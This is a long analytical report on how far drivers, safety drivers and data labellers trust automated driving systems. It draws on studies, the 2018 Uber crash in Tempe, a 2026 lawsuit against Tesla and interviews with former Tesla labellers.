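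The researchers call this an expectation mismatch. A driver must see a threat, realise that the car won't respond to it and then decide to act. Trust can interfere with the second and third steps without affecting the first, and an eye tracker detects failures only at the first. This is a serious problem for the usual assumption that a supervising driver who sees a danger will deal with it.

The trust ratings are weaker evidence than the crashes. Participants gave them after the event, and a person who has just driven into a bag may say "I trusted the car" to excuse the crash. Some also remarked, correctly, that this was a controlled test and that hitting the bag would probably not have been dangerous. A back-up safety driver was also in the car. The participants were Volvo employees driving a Volvo, so they may have expected more of it than other people would. On a public road, fear would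 probably make some of these drivers act. But they came to trust the car in half an hour, and owners, who have months, may come to trust theirs more.

A simulator study of hands-off Level 2 driving found a similar gap between seeing a hazard and acting on it. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports that people supervising the automation made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later than people driving manually, and had less time left before a collision. It found only one significant difference in how soon they first looked at a hazard, and treats it as possibly due to chance. The supervising drivers seem to have noticed the hazards about as early but waited longer to respond. A driver might wait because they trust the car, or just to see whether it will brake, which would delay even a driver who doubts the system.

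### Drivers on public roads

In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Ian Reagan and colleagues from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied what drivers do once the novelty has gone and no researcher is in the car, which simulators and test tracks can't show. They lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month and coded video of the volunteers' behavior. Ten drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. With Pilot Assist on, these drivers were more than twice as likely at the end of the month as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. By the end, they were also about 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist on as when they drove manually.

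Growing trust could explain the increase over time, which would fit what the AAA Foundation's volunteers said about becoming more comfortable without close monitoring. But the drivers may instead have learned how long they could ignore the car's reminders, or just got bored. There were also only ten drivers, and their cars had 2017 technology.

The 12-fold figure may be less worrying than it sounds, because a driver with no hands on the wheel can still watch the road. *FAT Schriftenreihe 369*, published by the German car industry's association (VDA), compared hands-off and hands-on Level 2 systems. With a monitor checking their gaze, drivers using hands-off systems paid similar or better visual attention to the road and took no longer to intervene at the system's limits. The association's members sell such systems, but the finding is plausible because a camera on the driver's face checks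 attention more directly than a sensor in the wheel. The comparison can't establish that either kind of system keeps drivers as attentive as manual driving does.

Morando, Gershon and colleagues, also at MIT, analysed 290 occasions on which Tesla owners switched Autopilot off, in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (2021). Drivers looked at the road less, and at things unrelated to driving more, before they switched it off than after. This is good evidence that people behave differently with Autopilot on, but it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the automation. Drivers often take over just as the road becomes more demanding, when they would look ahead more in any car. The study also didn't measure trust.

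### The case that Autopilot drivers stayed alert

The main challenge to the view that drivers who trust the system watch the road less also came from MIT. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Lex Fridman and colleagues used cameras in 21 Teslas to record about 323,000 miles of driving, about 112,000 of them with Autopilot on. Staff then examined what led up to almost 19,000 occasions when Autopilot was switched off, and how the driver behaved.

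Fridman and colleagues argued that supervision should be judged by whether the driver responds in time when the car has trouble, rather than by counting glances. A driver on an empty motorway can look at the dashboard for two seconds without much danger, and a good supervisor should perhaps save some effort for the places where the car has trouble. They called the ability to respond in time functional vigilance and concluded that the drivers had kept a high degree of it, even though they used Autopilot for more than a third of their miles.

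Victor and colleagues' finding that drivers can crash while looking at the road supports this distinction, since drivers can presumably also look away at times and still be safe. The Autopilot study also has advantages over the experiments, because its drivers used their own cars on their usual roads, over distances far longer than any simulator session. Bainbridge's argument doesn't imply that a supervisor will miss every failure, but a psychologist who had read only the laboratory work might have expected many more lapses than Fridman and colleagues reported.

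However, the method may make drivers look better than they were. The researchers examined only moments when someone took over, so they would have left out cases where a driver should have taken over but didn't, and the car got through by luck. The study can therefore show that the takeovers were mostly timely, but not how often drivers failed to take over when they should have.

The sample raises doubts too. These were owners of expensive cars who agreed to be filmed, and both facts probably favour careful drivers. More importantly, they were supervising the Autopilot of the late 2010s, which often needed correcting. Fridman and colleagues suggested that its frequent errors helped keep drivers alert. If that is right, their result is compatible with the Swedish one, in which people had spent half an hour with automation that needed little or no correction. The two studies have different implications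 for a newer system that errs once a month. Drivers who stayed alert because the old Autopilot kept surprising them have less reason to do so now, and the Munich drivers with perfect automation are probably the better model for them.

No study has settled this by measuring trust in a large sample of current owners before a failure, then recording where they looked and how they responded. For now, the most likely reading is that trust makes drivers watch the road less when they feel free to look away, and makes them slower to act even when they don't feel free to. The evidence for slower action comes mainly from staged events with few participants.

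### How many clean miles would justify looking away?

Some drivers would say they watch the road less because they have learned that the car doesn't need them to. A simple calculation shows how much a driver can learn from a clean record.

Suppose the car has the same small chance *p* of failing dangerously in each mile, independent of the other miles. The chance of driving *n* miles without a dangerous failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*pn*). The driver can exclude a failure rate with 95% confidence if this chance is below 5%, which requires *pn* to be greater than about 3, since e^(−3) is about 0.05. So after *n* miles without a dangerous failure, the driver can exclude only failure rates above about 3/*n* per mile.

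After 3,000 miles without a dangerous failure, which might take an owner three months to drive, a driver can exclude only failure rates above one per 1,000 miles. A car that fails once per 2,000 miles would still get through 3,000 miles without a failure more than a fifth of the time. The Autopilot user who had driven 30,000 miles could exclude rates above one per 10,000 miles, if the car had no dangerous failures in that distance.

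A driver would need 1.5 million miles without a failure to rule out a rate of one per 500,000 miles, which is roughly how often Americans have a crash that the police record. At 15,000 miles a year, that would take a century. The 21 Teslas at MIT covered 112,000 miles on Autopilot. Even if none of them had crashed in those miles, that would rule out only crash rates above about one per 37,000 miles, and only with a human supervising.

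These assumptions overstate how much a driver can learn from a clean record. Failures cluster in certain places and weather, so a clean record on a dry commute is little evidence of how the system will handle a snowy road elsewhere. Software updates also change the system. An owner who gets a new version every two months would drive about 2,500 miles on each, enough to rule out failure rates above one per 830 miles if none of those miles had a failure. The owner would then have to decide how much the record from earlier versions still counts. A mile also counts as clean only if the car would have managed it alone, and a driver who brakes early out of caution doesn't find out whether it would have.

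Experience can still help a driver spot a bad system, since one that fails every 50 miles will do so noticeably within a week. It can also teach the driver which junctions cause trouble, and so where to be most alert. The calculation doesn't prove that the car is dangerous, since an excellent system would also produce a clean record of 3,000 miles. But a driver can't tell from that record whether the system is excellent or mediocre, and would need to know to justify looking away.

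Drivers could borrow other people's experience, because a large fleet covers 1.5 million miles very quickly, but most of those miles had someone watching.

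## What do professional safety drivers think of the cars they supervise?

Most safety drivers who have described the job to researchers are willing to let the car handle ordinary traffic but would rather trust themselves in an emergency. The best evidence for this is a set of interviews in China. The American evidence consists of a federal investigation of one fatal crash, a lawsuit whose claims are untested, and some journalism. It reveals more about how companies manage safety drivers than about what the drivers think.

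### Twenty-six drivers in China

Between March and July 2022, Chu, Zong and colleagues interviewed 26 current and former safety drivers from eight Chinese companies for *Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023). The drivers had between six months and five and a half years of experience, and all had supervised Level 3 or Level 4 systems on city streets. Neither level of system could handle every situation, so drivers had to keep judging whether the car could cope, and take over before danger arose if it couldn't.

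Most of the 26 safety drivers had previously worked as taxi, lorry or ride-hailing drivers, and only two had a technical background. Unlike Tesla owners, they had no purchase to justify, though many had taken the job partly because they were excited about the technology.

They also had far more training than any owner gets. It lasted from a few weeks to a few months, starting on closed test grounds and moving to public roads with an experienced driver alongside. One safety driver said there were three exams and that about half of the group failed.

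### How their view of the car changed

Chu and colleagues divide the drivers' changing view of the car into three stages. In the first, before they start work, people know the car only from the news and social media, and may expect far too much or far too little of it. In the second, training quickly corrects these expectations. One driver had been scared even to get into the car, but grew comfortable within days and found that it drove better than expected. Another had believed the publicity, but found that the car was nothing like what they had seen on television and that they couldn't relax and let it drive.

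The third stage lasts for the rest of the job. The corrections become smaller and come more from the driver's own experience than from the company. One driver took about a year to know the car well enough to predict what it would do.

Several drivers said their classroom training helped little on the road, which fits the Swedish test-track experiments, where classroom training barely reduced crashes. The company had told one driver that the radar often missed low objects, but the driver found it hard to use that knowledge when an obstacle suddenly appeared. The driver absorbed the lesson after being startled by one, but a near miss on a public road is an alarming way to train someone.

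Chu and colleagues say that in this third stage the drivers' understanding of the car came to match what it could do. That may be right, but the interviews can't confirm it. The researchers had no independent record of how well the cars drove, so they can't distinguish drivers whose trust matched the car's abilities from drivers whose opinions had just stopped changing. The drivers couldn't tell either, because after the first months their employers seldom checked whether they understood the car correctly, and nobody gave them a right answer to compare with their own.

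The safety drivers' explanations of the car's mistakes resembled those of the owners Perry and Ammari interviewed. The drivers tended to blame the parts they could see. If the car stalled, one would check the radar and cameras before considering the software. Most of what they knew about the software came from engineers who had time to chat during rides. Some drivers kept their ideas to themselves. One waited to be certain before mentioning a guess about a fault, for fear of being wrong in front of the professionals. A company will therefore miss some of what its safety drivers notice.

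### What a software update undoes

Drivers had to revise their understanding of the car whenever the company changed its software or hardware. One said that engineers explained only roughly what had changed in a new version and didn't know when it might go wrong. Another remembered a version with many strange faults that the engineers couldn't explain. A third was told during a remote debugging session that the car had been fixed, then nearly hit an obstacle while testing it.

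Some of what a driver knows about the car still holds after a software update, since the roads and the sensors usually stay the same, but the driver can't tell which parts. If a driver has learned over six months that the car gives way to scooters, and the new version is worse at this, the driver will react more slowly than a novice would, because the driver expects the car to give way. And if it takes a year to get to know a car whose software changes several times a year, the driver never fully gets to know the current version.

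In interviews by Mukherjee and colleagues and by Nordhoff and Hagenzieker, some owners said updates raised their trust and others said updates lowered it. The safety drivers seem to have been warier, perhaps because their job was to find faults in the new version.

Updates could also change what drivers thought of the company. One felt satisfied when a fault they had reported disappeared a few days later. Another had reported a problem at one junction several times, but the car still made the mistake every time it got there, and the driver concluded that the engineers didn't want to pay attention to them.

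### Early takeovers and late ones

When safety drivers take over, they may prevent a crash, and they also create a record that engineers use to find the fault. These purposes conflict because a driver who brakes at the first sign of trouble keeps everyone safe, but nobody learns whether the car would have dealt with the problem a moment later.

The Chinese companies resolved this conflict in opposite ways. One driver's employer wanted its drivers to be slower to take over, because intervening immediately would hide what the car was about to do wrong. Another driver's manager insisted that they take over as soon as anything felt wrong, rather than risk company property and their own safety to test the car's limits. In calm conditions, most drivers followed their employer's rule. One admitted to sometimes letting the car keep behaving strangely on an empty road to see what would happen.

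A small delay in braking can cause a collision. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a stationary obstacle, and its driver needs one second to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared. The car covers about 14 metres during the reaction and another 14 while braking, so the driver must decide to brake at least 28 metres, or two seconds, from the obstacle. A driver who decides half a second later will hit it at about 35 km/h. An alert driver with a foot over the brake may react faster, but anyone told to wait for the most informative moment is working close to that limit.

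Former Tesla test drivers have described similar pressure to wait. The Drive's *Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever* covers Project Rodeo, a Tesla programme in which paid drivers test the self-driving software on public roads. Supervisors would tell drivers they had taken over too soon, even when the situation had become uncomfortable. As a result, cars ran red lights and stop signs, broke speed limits and crossed double yellow lines. Drivers felt they had to let risky situations continue, and sometimes create them, to keep their jobs. John Bernal, a former test driver and data analyst, said nobody ever told him to break the law deliberately to collect data. That is compatible with the other accounts, because a supervisor can discourage early takeovers without asking anyone to run a red light. These are former workers' recollections, so they can't show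 how common the practice was or whether it continues.

The rule also affects the statistics. Companies often judge a system by the distance it drives between interventions, and Reuters reports that Tesla displayed this figure for FSD on large screens in an office in Utah. If a company tells its drivers to wait longer before intervening, the car will resolve some situations that would previously have counted as interventions, and the figure will rise without any change to the software. Anyone comparing two companies, or two years at one company, would need to know what instructions the drivers had.

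For the same reason, when a professional takes over is poor evidence of how much they trust the car. A safety driver who waits until the last second may think the car drives very badly but be following instructions to wait.

### Whose judgement they trust in an emergency

Drivers told Chu and colleagues that when they sensed real danger, they ignored the company's rule and took the wheel. One said there was no time to think about what the company wanted. Of the 26 drivers, 21 preferred to take control in a risky situation even if the car's decision might be correct. One said that even if the car had often been right and they had been wrong, they would still override it the next time.

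Taken literally, that last statement is distrust in Lee and See's sense, because no record of success would change it. But a driver who thinks the car is usually right can still have good reason to override it. Suppose the car would get through 95 of 100 alarming situations and crash in the other five, and the driver can't tell which five. Taking over every time is safer if the driver would crash in fewer than five of the 100. Whether the driver can do that depends on how much time is left, so rules that delay takeovers make the driver's distrust less useful and a crash more likely.

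Chu and colleagues are less confident in the drivers' instincts. They cite an estimate that people making a rushed supervisory decision in an unexpected, high-stakes situation will almost certainly get it wrong. That seems much too pessimistic for driving, where people often brake successfully for unexpected hazards. But a driver can make things worse, such as by swerving into the next lane when the car was about to stop.

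Chu and colleagues note that their result contradicts two earlier studies, in which people who had to decide quickly tended to accept an automated car's suggestion over their own decision. The Swedish drivers who watched their car head for a rubbish bag did something similar. Safety drivers differ because their employers tell them to expect the car to make mistakes. The safety drivers also said they couldn't see quickly enough what the car had decided or why, so they had little besides their own judgement to rely on.

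The drivers also had a reason to take over that had nothing to do with the car's ability. Chinese traffic law held the safety driver responsible even for violations the software committed. One driver said the company would pay some compensation for a fine but couldn't restore lost licence points, and these drivers needed their licences to earn a living. Eight of the 26 said they could be punished or fired over an accident, and two-thirds thought their company's way of assigning blame was unfair. One said drivers were at fault in a crash either way, because taking over just beforehand might have helped cause it and not taking over meant they had failed to do their job.

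Some companies accepted full responsibility for a collision if the driver had not interfered with the system. This gives drivers a reason to keep their hands off the wheel as a crash approaches. The drivers who discussed it said they would take over anyway, even if it was too late to help. They probably meant it, although few people would tell an interviewer that they would let a crash happen to protect their record.

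### Do professionals stay alert?

Of the 26 safety drivers, 24 said that supervising the car took much more attention than driving it themselves. Few thought their attention faded, even over long periods, although Bainbridge's argument about monitoring should apply to them as much as to anyone. Some said they grew more alert or more tense as a drive went on. One found the work so mentally demanding that they were exhausted by the end of the day.

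Safety drivers' experience might differ from that of people in a simulator for several reasons. They typically drove for no more than an hour before a break. City streets gave them plenty to look at, and the cars made enough mistakes to keep them interested. Fridman and colleagues explained the alertness of early Autopilot users in the same way. Safety drivers could also be hurt, and one prayed every morning to come home safely.

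But these are drivers' own reports about the work they are paid to do. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that participants may not have wanted to admit neglecting it, and nobody checked their answers against video from the cars. I take the answers as good evidence that the job is tiring but weak evidence that safety drivers keep watching. In the best-documented case of a safety driver who stopped watching, someone was killed.

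### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, and the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

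The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it changed the label it discarded its record of her movement. It therefore failed to predict that she would cross the car's path, and recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to stop the car from braking violently at false alarms. The company had also disabled Volvo's automatic braking whenever Uber's system was driving, so Vasquez was the only real safeguard.

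Investigators found that the safety driver's personal phone had been streaming a television programme and that she had looked down repeatedly during the trip. She looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Her lawyers later said that she had only been listening to the programme. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

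The NTSB called the safety driver's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop checking a machine that seems to work. That is plausible, but the NTSB inferred it from her behaviour, which boredom could also explain. Uber needed to guard against both complacency and boredom, but the investigators found that it had not guarded against either.

Until about five months before the crash, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record what the system did. It then removed the second person and had the driver do both jobs, with a new display meant to make the recording easier. The NTSB found that this increased the demands on the driver. It also left nobody else in the car to notice and warn a driver who was looking at a phone.

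Uber banned its drivers from using phones and had a camera pointed at them, but managers rarely checked the recordings to see whether drivers followed the rule. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate assessment of the risks, poor oversight of its drivers, and lack of protection against complacency. It blamed all three on the company's weak safety culture, which an Uber manager had warned executives about in an email only days before the crash.

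People usually conclude that Vasquez trusted the car too much. Uber's managers also trusted Vasquez too much, or at least trusted that any safety driver would keep watching alone at night with almost nobody checking, even though they had the means to find out whether this was true.

### One manager for 38 operators

Javier Medrano, a former Tesla manager, sued the company in federal court in Houston in July 2026. He alleges that Tesla left its test drivers in the city with far too little oversight, and that it fired him for warning that nobody could safely manage the test fleet there alone.

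According to Independent en Español's *Probadores de autos autónomos de Tesla habrían estado tan saturados*, Medrano joined Tesla in October 2023 and became the only manager of its Houston test operation about eight months later. The team then grew from 15 test operators to 38, who tested FSD around the clock in three shifts. His job was to audit the cars' recordings, ride along with operators every week and follow up any safety incident. He worked 60 to 80 hours a week and was on call at weekends, but much of the checking didn't get done.

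The complaint compares the ratio of 38 operators to one manager with what it calls a mandatory baseline of 15 to one. The baseline comes from a May 2024 message on Tesla's internal chat, in which the director of Autopilot told managers he wanted about one team leader for every 15 drivers. A court might see that as a safety rule or as a staffing target. The 38 operators weren't all on the road together. If Tesla spread them evenly over three shifts, about 13 would have been working at any moment, which is fewer than 15. That doesn't help Tesla much, because one person can't cover three shifts. If the weekly ride-alongs took even an hour per operator, Medrano would have spent 38 hours a week on them before looking at any recordings.

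Medrano says he told the director in February 2025 that oversight was breaking down, and that the director responded by warning him about his performance. In late March he asked for at least a week off and called the request his distress signal. At 2:05 a.m. on 30 March, an operator phoned him after a collision. He says he took the call while asleep, laughed, gave unsafe instructions and remembered nothing the next day. The operator stayed at the scene for an hour, where someone who appeared to be drunk approached her. Tesla fired Medrano on 1 May. The director blamed him for not delegating, but Medrano says he had nobody to delegate to.

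News outlets describe the collision differently. Electrek's *Tesla self-driving manager describes scary conditions in robotaxi testing* reports that the test car hit a member of the public, whereas Kenney's (2026) *New Lawsuit From Tesla Manager Calls Self-Driving EVs 'Rolling Hazards'* reports that another vehicle sideswiped the test car. Independent en Español describes a crash involving another motorist, which fits Kenney's account better. If Kenney is right, the collision is not evidence that the software drove badly. Medrano's complaint about the collision concerns what happened afterwards.

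The outlets also differ over the source of the claim that Tesla trains its operators to intervene as late as possible. Richman (2026), in *Ex-Tesla Manager Labels Self-Driving Car Tests 'Highly Dangerous' In New Lawsuit*, attributes it to the lawsuit, while Independent en Español credits earlier reporting by Business Insider. If the lawsuit does make the claim, the manager's allegation adds a named witness to the accounts of the Project Rodeo drivers, and he would have known what test operators were told.

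Tesla did not respond when journalists asked for comment, and no answer to the complaint has been reported. No court has yet tested Medrano's claims, and the pretrial conference is set for 19 November 2026. Medrano is representing himself, wants his job back along with lost pay, and now works for a rival electric carmaker. He has obvious reasons to present Tesla in a bad light and to blame exhaustion for a phone call he handled badly. But much of his account should be easy to check, because Tesla would have the staffing records, the chat message and his emails.

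Even if Medrano proves every allegation, we would learn little about whether the Houston operators trusted their cars. The allegations are more useful as a comparison with Uber's operation in Tempe. Uber had recordings of its drivers but seldom looked at them, and Medrano alleges that Tesla gave one man more recordings than he could review.

### The monitors in Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with safety monitors in the front passenger seat and other people watching remotely, according to Reuters. Both groups were there to take control if necessary. A monitor in the passenger seat may see a mistake as early as a safety driver would, but has fewer ways to correct it.

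eWeek's *Not So Autonomous* reports that Tesla has admitted its remote staff occasionally drive the robotaxis themselves, rather than only advising the software. The company refused to disclose how often, saying the answer would reveal trade secrets. Without that number, outsiders can't judge how much of the service's record is due to the software.

The share of Tesla robotaxis with a monitor in the passenger seat has fallen since the launch, but it is hard to tell by how much. eWeek reports, citing Tesla, that most of the roughly 50 cars still carried a monitor and a handful did not. In late May 2026, Reuters also put the Austin fleet at about 50, and its reporter had recently seen monitors in some of the cars. Neither outlet gives an exact number of cars with monitors. Tesla extended the service to Dallas and Houston in April 2026. The company's permit requires a human driver in the San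 Francisco Bay Area, where its chief executive, Elon Musk, has also claimed to run robotaxis.

Fewer monitors could mean that the software has improved, that Tesla has become more willing to accept risk, or that remote staff have taken over some of the work. The monitors would be well placed to say which, but their views of the cars are unknown. Reuters interviewed former data labellers and a former engineer for its investigation but quoted no monitor or remote operator, and eWeek relied on what Tesla disclosed. The interviews with Chinese safety drivers are a poor substitute, because those drivers could take the wheel when they stopped trusting the car.

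## What do data labellers see, and why would most of those interviewed not ride?

Data labellers see many of the car's mistakes because part of their job is to study them. This biased selection of clips may be much of the reason seven of the nine former Tesla labellers Reuters interviewed wouldn't trust FSD to drive them. But labellers also learned which faults Tesla was in no hurry to fix and how much work went into its public demonstrations, and the selection of clips can't explain that testimony.

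The evidence is journalism, nearly all of it about one company and most of it from anonymous former workers.

### Seven out of nine

For an investigation published on 28 May 2026, Reuters interviewed nine former labellers and one former self-driving engineer. One labeller said "We have all seen it fail", and another said he wouldn't ride in a Tesla robotaxi even if someone paid him. The reporters did not see the videos and relied on the labellers' descriptions of them. Tesla didn't respond to detailed questions.

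Reuters doesn't report what the other two labellers thought, so they may trust FSD or may not have given a clear answer. It also doesn't explain how it found the nine or when each left Tesla. For an earlier story, it contacted more than 300 former employees who had worked on Tesla's self-driving system, and more than a dozen agreed to answer questions, according to The Guardian's *Tesla workers shared ‘intimate’ car camera images, ex-employees allege* (2023). If the response rate was similar this time, the nine were unusually willing to talk about Tesla, and people with a complaint have more reason to talk. Even if Reuters had picked nine labellers at random, seven of them refusing to ride would be compatible with anywhere from about 40% to 97% of all labellers feeling the same way.

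It is also unclear whether the seven had in mind a supervised car or one with nobody at the wheel. Reuters reports that they "wouldn't trust FSD to drive them" but doesn't give the wording of the question.

Later coverage was unclear about who these people were. Carscoops refers to current and former employees and to "self-driving engineers", but all nine labellers had left Tesla, and Reuters interviewed only one engineer, who had also left. Electrek's headline about Tesla's "own AI trainers" seems to refer to current staff, though Reuters' headline also left out "former". Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to NHTSA that quotes the engineer as "another former employee" in a paragraph about labellers, so a reader would probably assume the engineer was a labeller.

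Other retellings overstated what the labellers had seen. The Next Web says they saw FSD fail daily, but Reuters says only that they saw it fail regularly. In *Tesla Insiders Admit They Wouldn't Use FSD*, Futurism is inclined to believe the labellers because they had direct access to terabytes of footage. According to Reuters, managers closely controlled access to the footage, and labellers saw only the clips their managers gave them.

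### Thirty seconds at a time

Tesla at first paid outsiders to label its images. In 2016, Samasource, a non-profit with an office in Nairobi, supplied about 400 workers. Tesla became unhappy with their accuracy, and a former Tesla employee told Reuters that the workers would mark fire hydrants as pedestrians. The Guardian's text quotes none of the Nairobi labellers, so it gives only Tesla's side. Tesla then built its own labelling department, which had more than 1,000 people by August 2021.

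These jobs were insecure. In June 2022 Tesla laid off about 200 of the roughly 350 people at a labelling office in San Mateo, California, most of them hourly workers, according to Fortune (2022). It kept hiring elsewhere, and by February 2023 it had 675 labelling staff in Buffalo, New York. In a 2025 hiring notice for its Utah office, Tesla required no experience of AI or labelling and promised on-site training.

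The most detailed account of the work comes from Business Insider, which spoke to 17 current and former labellers in 2024. They reviewed one 30-second clip at a time for about $20 an hour, according to *Tesla Autopilot staff allegedly told to ignore road rules when training system* (2024). Quartz quotes more of the report. One program set how long each clip should take, and workers who were consistently slower could expect a poor performance review. Another recorded how long workers were active in the labelling software, and managers expected between five and seven and a half hours a day, depending on the worker's level. A single batch might include clips from several countries with different road rules.

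Workers in Buffalo started a union campaign in 2023, and organisers complained of low pay and excessive monitoring, CBS News reported. Celli, one of the workers, told the Portland Press Herald that they had "such a rush to get things done" that it wasn't clear anyone had thought the work through. Five of the labellers in the 2026 investigation also described a rushed office where priorities kept changing, and they blamed its chronic turnover on monotony and generally low pay.

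The high turnover makes it slightly less worrying that all nine had left, since leaving such a job isn't a sign of a particular grudge. The working conditions also give labellers a reason for distrust unrelated to crashes. Someone who has marked up video under time pressure, next to colleagues with a few weeks' experience, knows how reliable the labels are. In Lee and See's terms, this is distrust based on process, which a car's owner has no way to acquire.

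### Which clips, and which faults

The former labellers described cars on FSD that failed to pull over for emergency vehicles, left motorcyclists too little room and didn't brake on motorway exits. One car hit a concrete wall. Another drove into a construction zone and nearly struck the workers, and three people remembered cars hitting animals at speed without braking.

One team, based in Palo Alto, worked on near misses with pedestrians and had special permission to view the footage. One labeller said colleagues called it the "trauma team". Engineers guarded these clips, but they occasionally reached other teams. Two people said they had seen drivers take over at the last second because FSD hadn't recognised someone on a pedestrian crossing, and two others recalled videos from 2025 in which cars nearly hit children.

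Four of the labellers said that managers often launched projects because a mistake had appeared in the news or on social media. In one widely shared video, light bouncing off a passenger's watch blinded a camera and shut FSD down, and Tesla began a project on sunlight. News reports of cars failing to stop at railway crossings prompted another. Choosing projects this way has some merit, because outsiders can notice faults that a company's own filters miss. But a fault that makes a good video isn't necessarily the one most likely to hurt somebody, and labellers could see which faults had yet to be addressed.

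Speeding was one of those. Five labellers said it appeared regularly in the clips and that engineers and people above them treated it as a low priority. One said cars regularly went 20 to 30 mph over the limit after Tesla introduced a more aggressive setting called "Mad Max". Another reported a car doing 60 mph in a 25 mph zone. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 60 mph needs nearly six times the braking distance of one at 25 mph.

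Some of this may be deliberate. Several of Business Insider's interviewees said managers told them to ignore "No Turn on Red" or "No U-Turn" signs, so the software wouldn't learn to obey them. One thought the aim was for the car to drive as a person would instead of just following the rules. People speed, and a car trained to drive like them will probably speed too. Tesla could argue that speeding to keep up with traffic is less urgent to fix than failing to detect a pedestrian. That is reasonable at 5 mph over the limit but hard to defend at 35 mph over.

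A labeller who objects to this is judging what Tesla wants the car to do, which Lee and See call purpose, rather than how well the car does it. Seeing a better sample of clips would therefore not answer the objection.

### A hundred near misses a day

Failures to notice pedestrians are different because their frequency matters most. Labellers can't tell how often they happen, and the following invented numbers illustrate why.

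Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles a day on the software and has one near miss with a pedestrian every 100,000 miles, or 100 a day. If the cars save a clip of each one and five labellers share the clips, each labeller watches 20 people nearly get run over every day. If engineers then cut the near-miss rate tenfold, each labeller sees two a day. But if the fleet also grows tenfold, each sees 20 again, even though the cars are ten times safer per mile.

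By contrast, a labeller who watches clips chosen at random would rarely see a near miss. At 30 mph, a 30-second clip covers a quarter of a mile, so only one clip in 400,000 would contain one. At 400 clips a day, the labeller would wait an average of 1,000 working days, or about four years, to see one. With the better software, the wait would be 40 years. This labeller would probably leave Tesla thinking that the car never endangers pedestrians. Both labellers would have watched the same software without learning how often it fails.

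Tesla has a good reason to filter clips this way, since engineers can't correct a fault from footage of empty roads. The filter may also change without labellers noticing. If a team can label 100 clips a day and the number of near misses falls to ten, managers will probably fill the queue with milder cases, and the team's day will look much the same.

The selection can also hide failures. Most labellers weren't supposed to see the trauma team's clips, so some may never have seen the worst near misses. Some crashes may not produce a clip at all. In a safety report cited in the letter from Senator Markey's office, Tesla acknowledges that poor mobile coverage or damage to a car's communication system can prevent an event from being captured. Overall, selection probably makes the software look worse to labellers than it is, but some may underestimate its most serious faults.

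The labellers' accounts also overlap. In 2021 a video of a Tesla hitting a child on a bicycle spread around the San Mateo office through private chats "like wildfire", one former employee said. Four people later told Business Insider about what sounds like the same video. Someone counting each account as a separate crash could count the same one several times. The clips also don't all involve software failures. Some showed other vehicles crashing near a Tesla, and in its account of the bicycle crash, The Guardian doesn't mention whether Autopilot was on.

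### What a labeller can judge

A single clip can show that a type of failure exists, such as a car on FSD driving past a school bus with its stop sign out, however rarely it happens. Two of the former labellers said they had seen clips of this. Such clips are also useful because regulators may have no other record of these failures. As the letter to NHTSA notes, federal crash data exclude near misses and illegally passed school buses, since nothing was hit.

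Labellers who stay long enough can notice whether a fault persists. Cars on Autopilot once had trouble backing out of garages and were confused by shadows and garden hoses. Labellers marked up objects in videos from inside garages, and the problem was eventually solved, according to The Guardian. FSD's trouble with school buses has lasted longer. The Dawn Project, which campaigns on technology safety, broadcast advertisements about it during the Super Bowl in 2023 and 2024. Five of the former labellers described teams working on the problem, and Reuters lists handling school buses among the basic tasks that FSD still struggled with in recent months. The fault has persisted despite years of publicity and dedicated work, so it is probably not simple to fix.

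This kind of judgement also depends on which clips managers send. If they stop sending garage clips, a labeller will stop seeing garage failures whether or not anyone has fixed them. A labeller's report that an old fault has come back is therefore more reliable than a report that it has gone away.

Two of the labellers said the software was still erratic as Tesla prepared for the Austin launch, and that each update improved some behaviour and worsened the rest. Screens in the Utah office showed the miles between interventions, which one former employee said "would go up and down like the stock market", with no consistent improvement.

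This is the only figure in the labellers' accounts that resembles a failure rate, so it deserves more weight than the frightening clips, but it is still one person's memory of a graph. It depends on where people drive and how readily they take over, and Reuters doesn't specify whether it covered owners, test drivers or both. Bad weather or a switch to harder streets could lower it even while the software was improving. Tesla could settle the matter by publishing the numbers. For now, the nearest public equivalent is the FSD Community Tracker, a crowd-sourced project that Fortune (2025) considers the most reliable public data on the technology, though its results depend on which drivers decide to take part.

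### Preparing the route

Labellers did much of the preparation for a launch themselves, so they are best placed to judge how much was done. The selection of clips hardly affects that judgment.

In October 2024 Tesla showed about 20 prototypes of its two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, driving slowly around a film studio's lot near Los Angeles. Two former labellers said that for weeks beforehand, staff had tested the cars there every night from 6 p.m. until dawn and filmed the route. Labellers spent hundreds of hours marking kerbs and road markings in the video to avoid an embarrassing mistake in front of the guests.

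The preparation for Austin was much larger. For months before the robotaxi service opened in June 2025, Tesla filmed traffic lights, signs and other features of the zone where the cars would operate. Labellers marked up the footage so the software could handle tasks such as picking up passengers and responding to emergency vehicles. Three labellers said the Utah labelling staff doubled to about 300 in the six months before the launch and worked mainly on Austin. One of them said the result was that they had "trained a car" to work in a restricted area.

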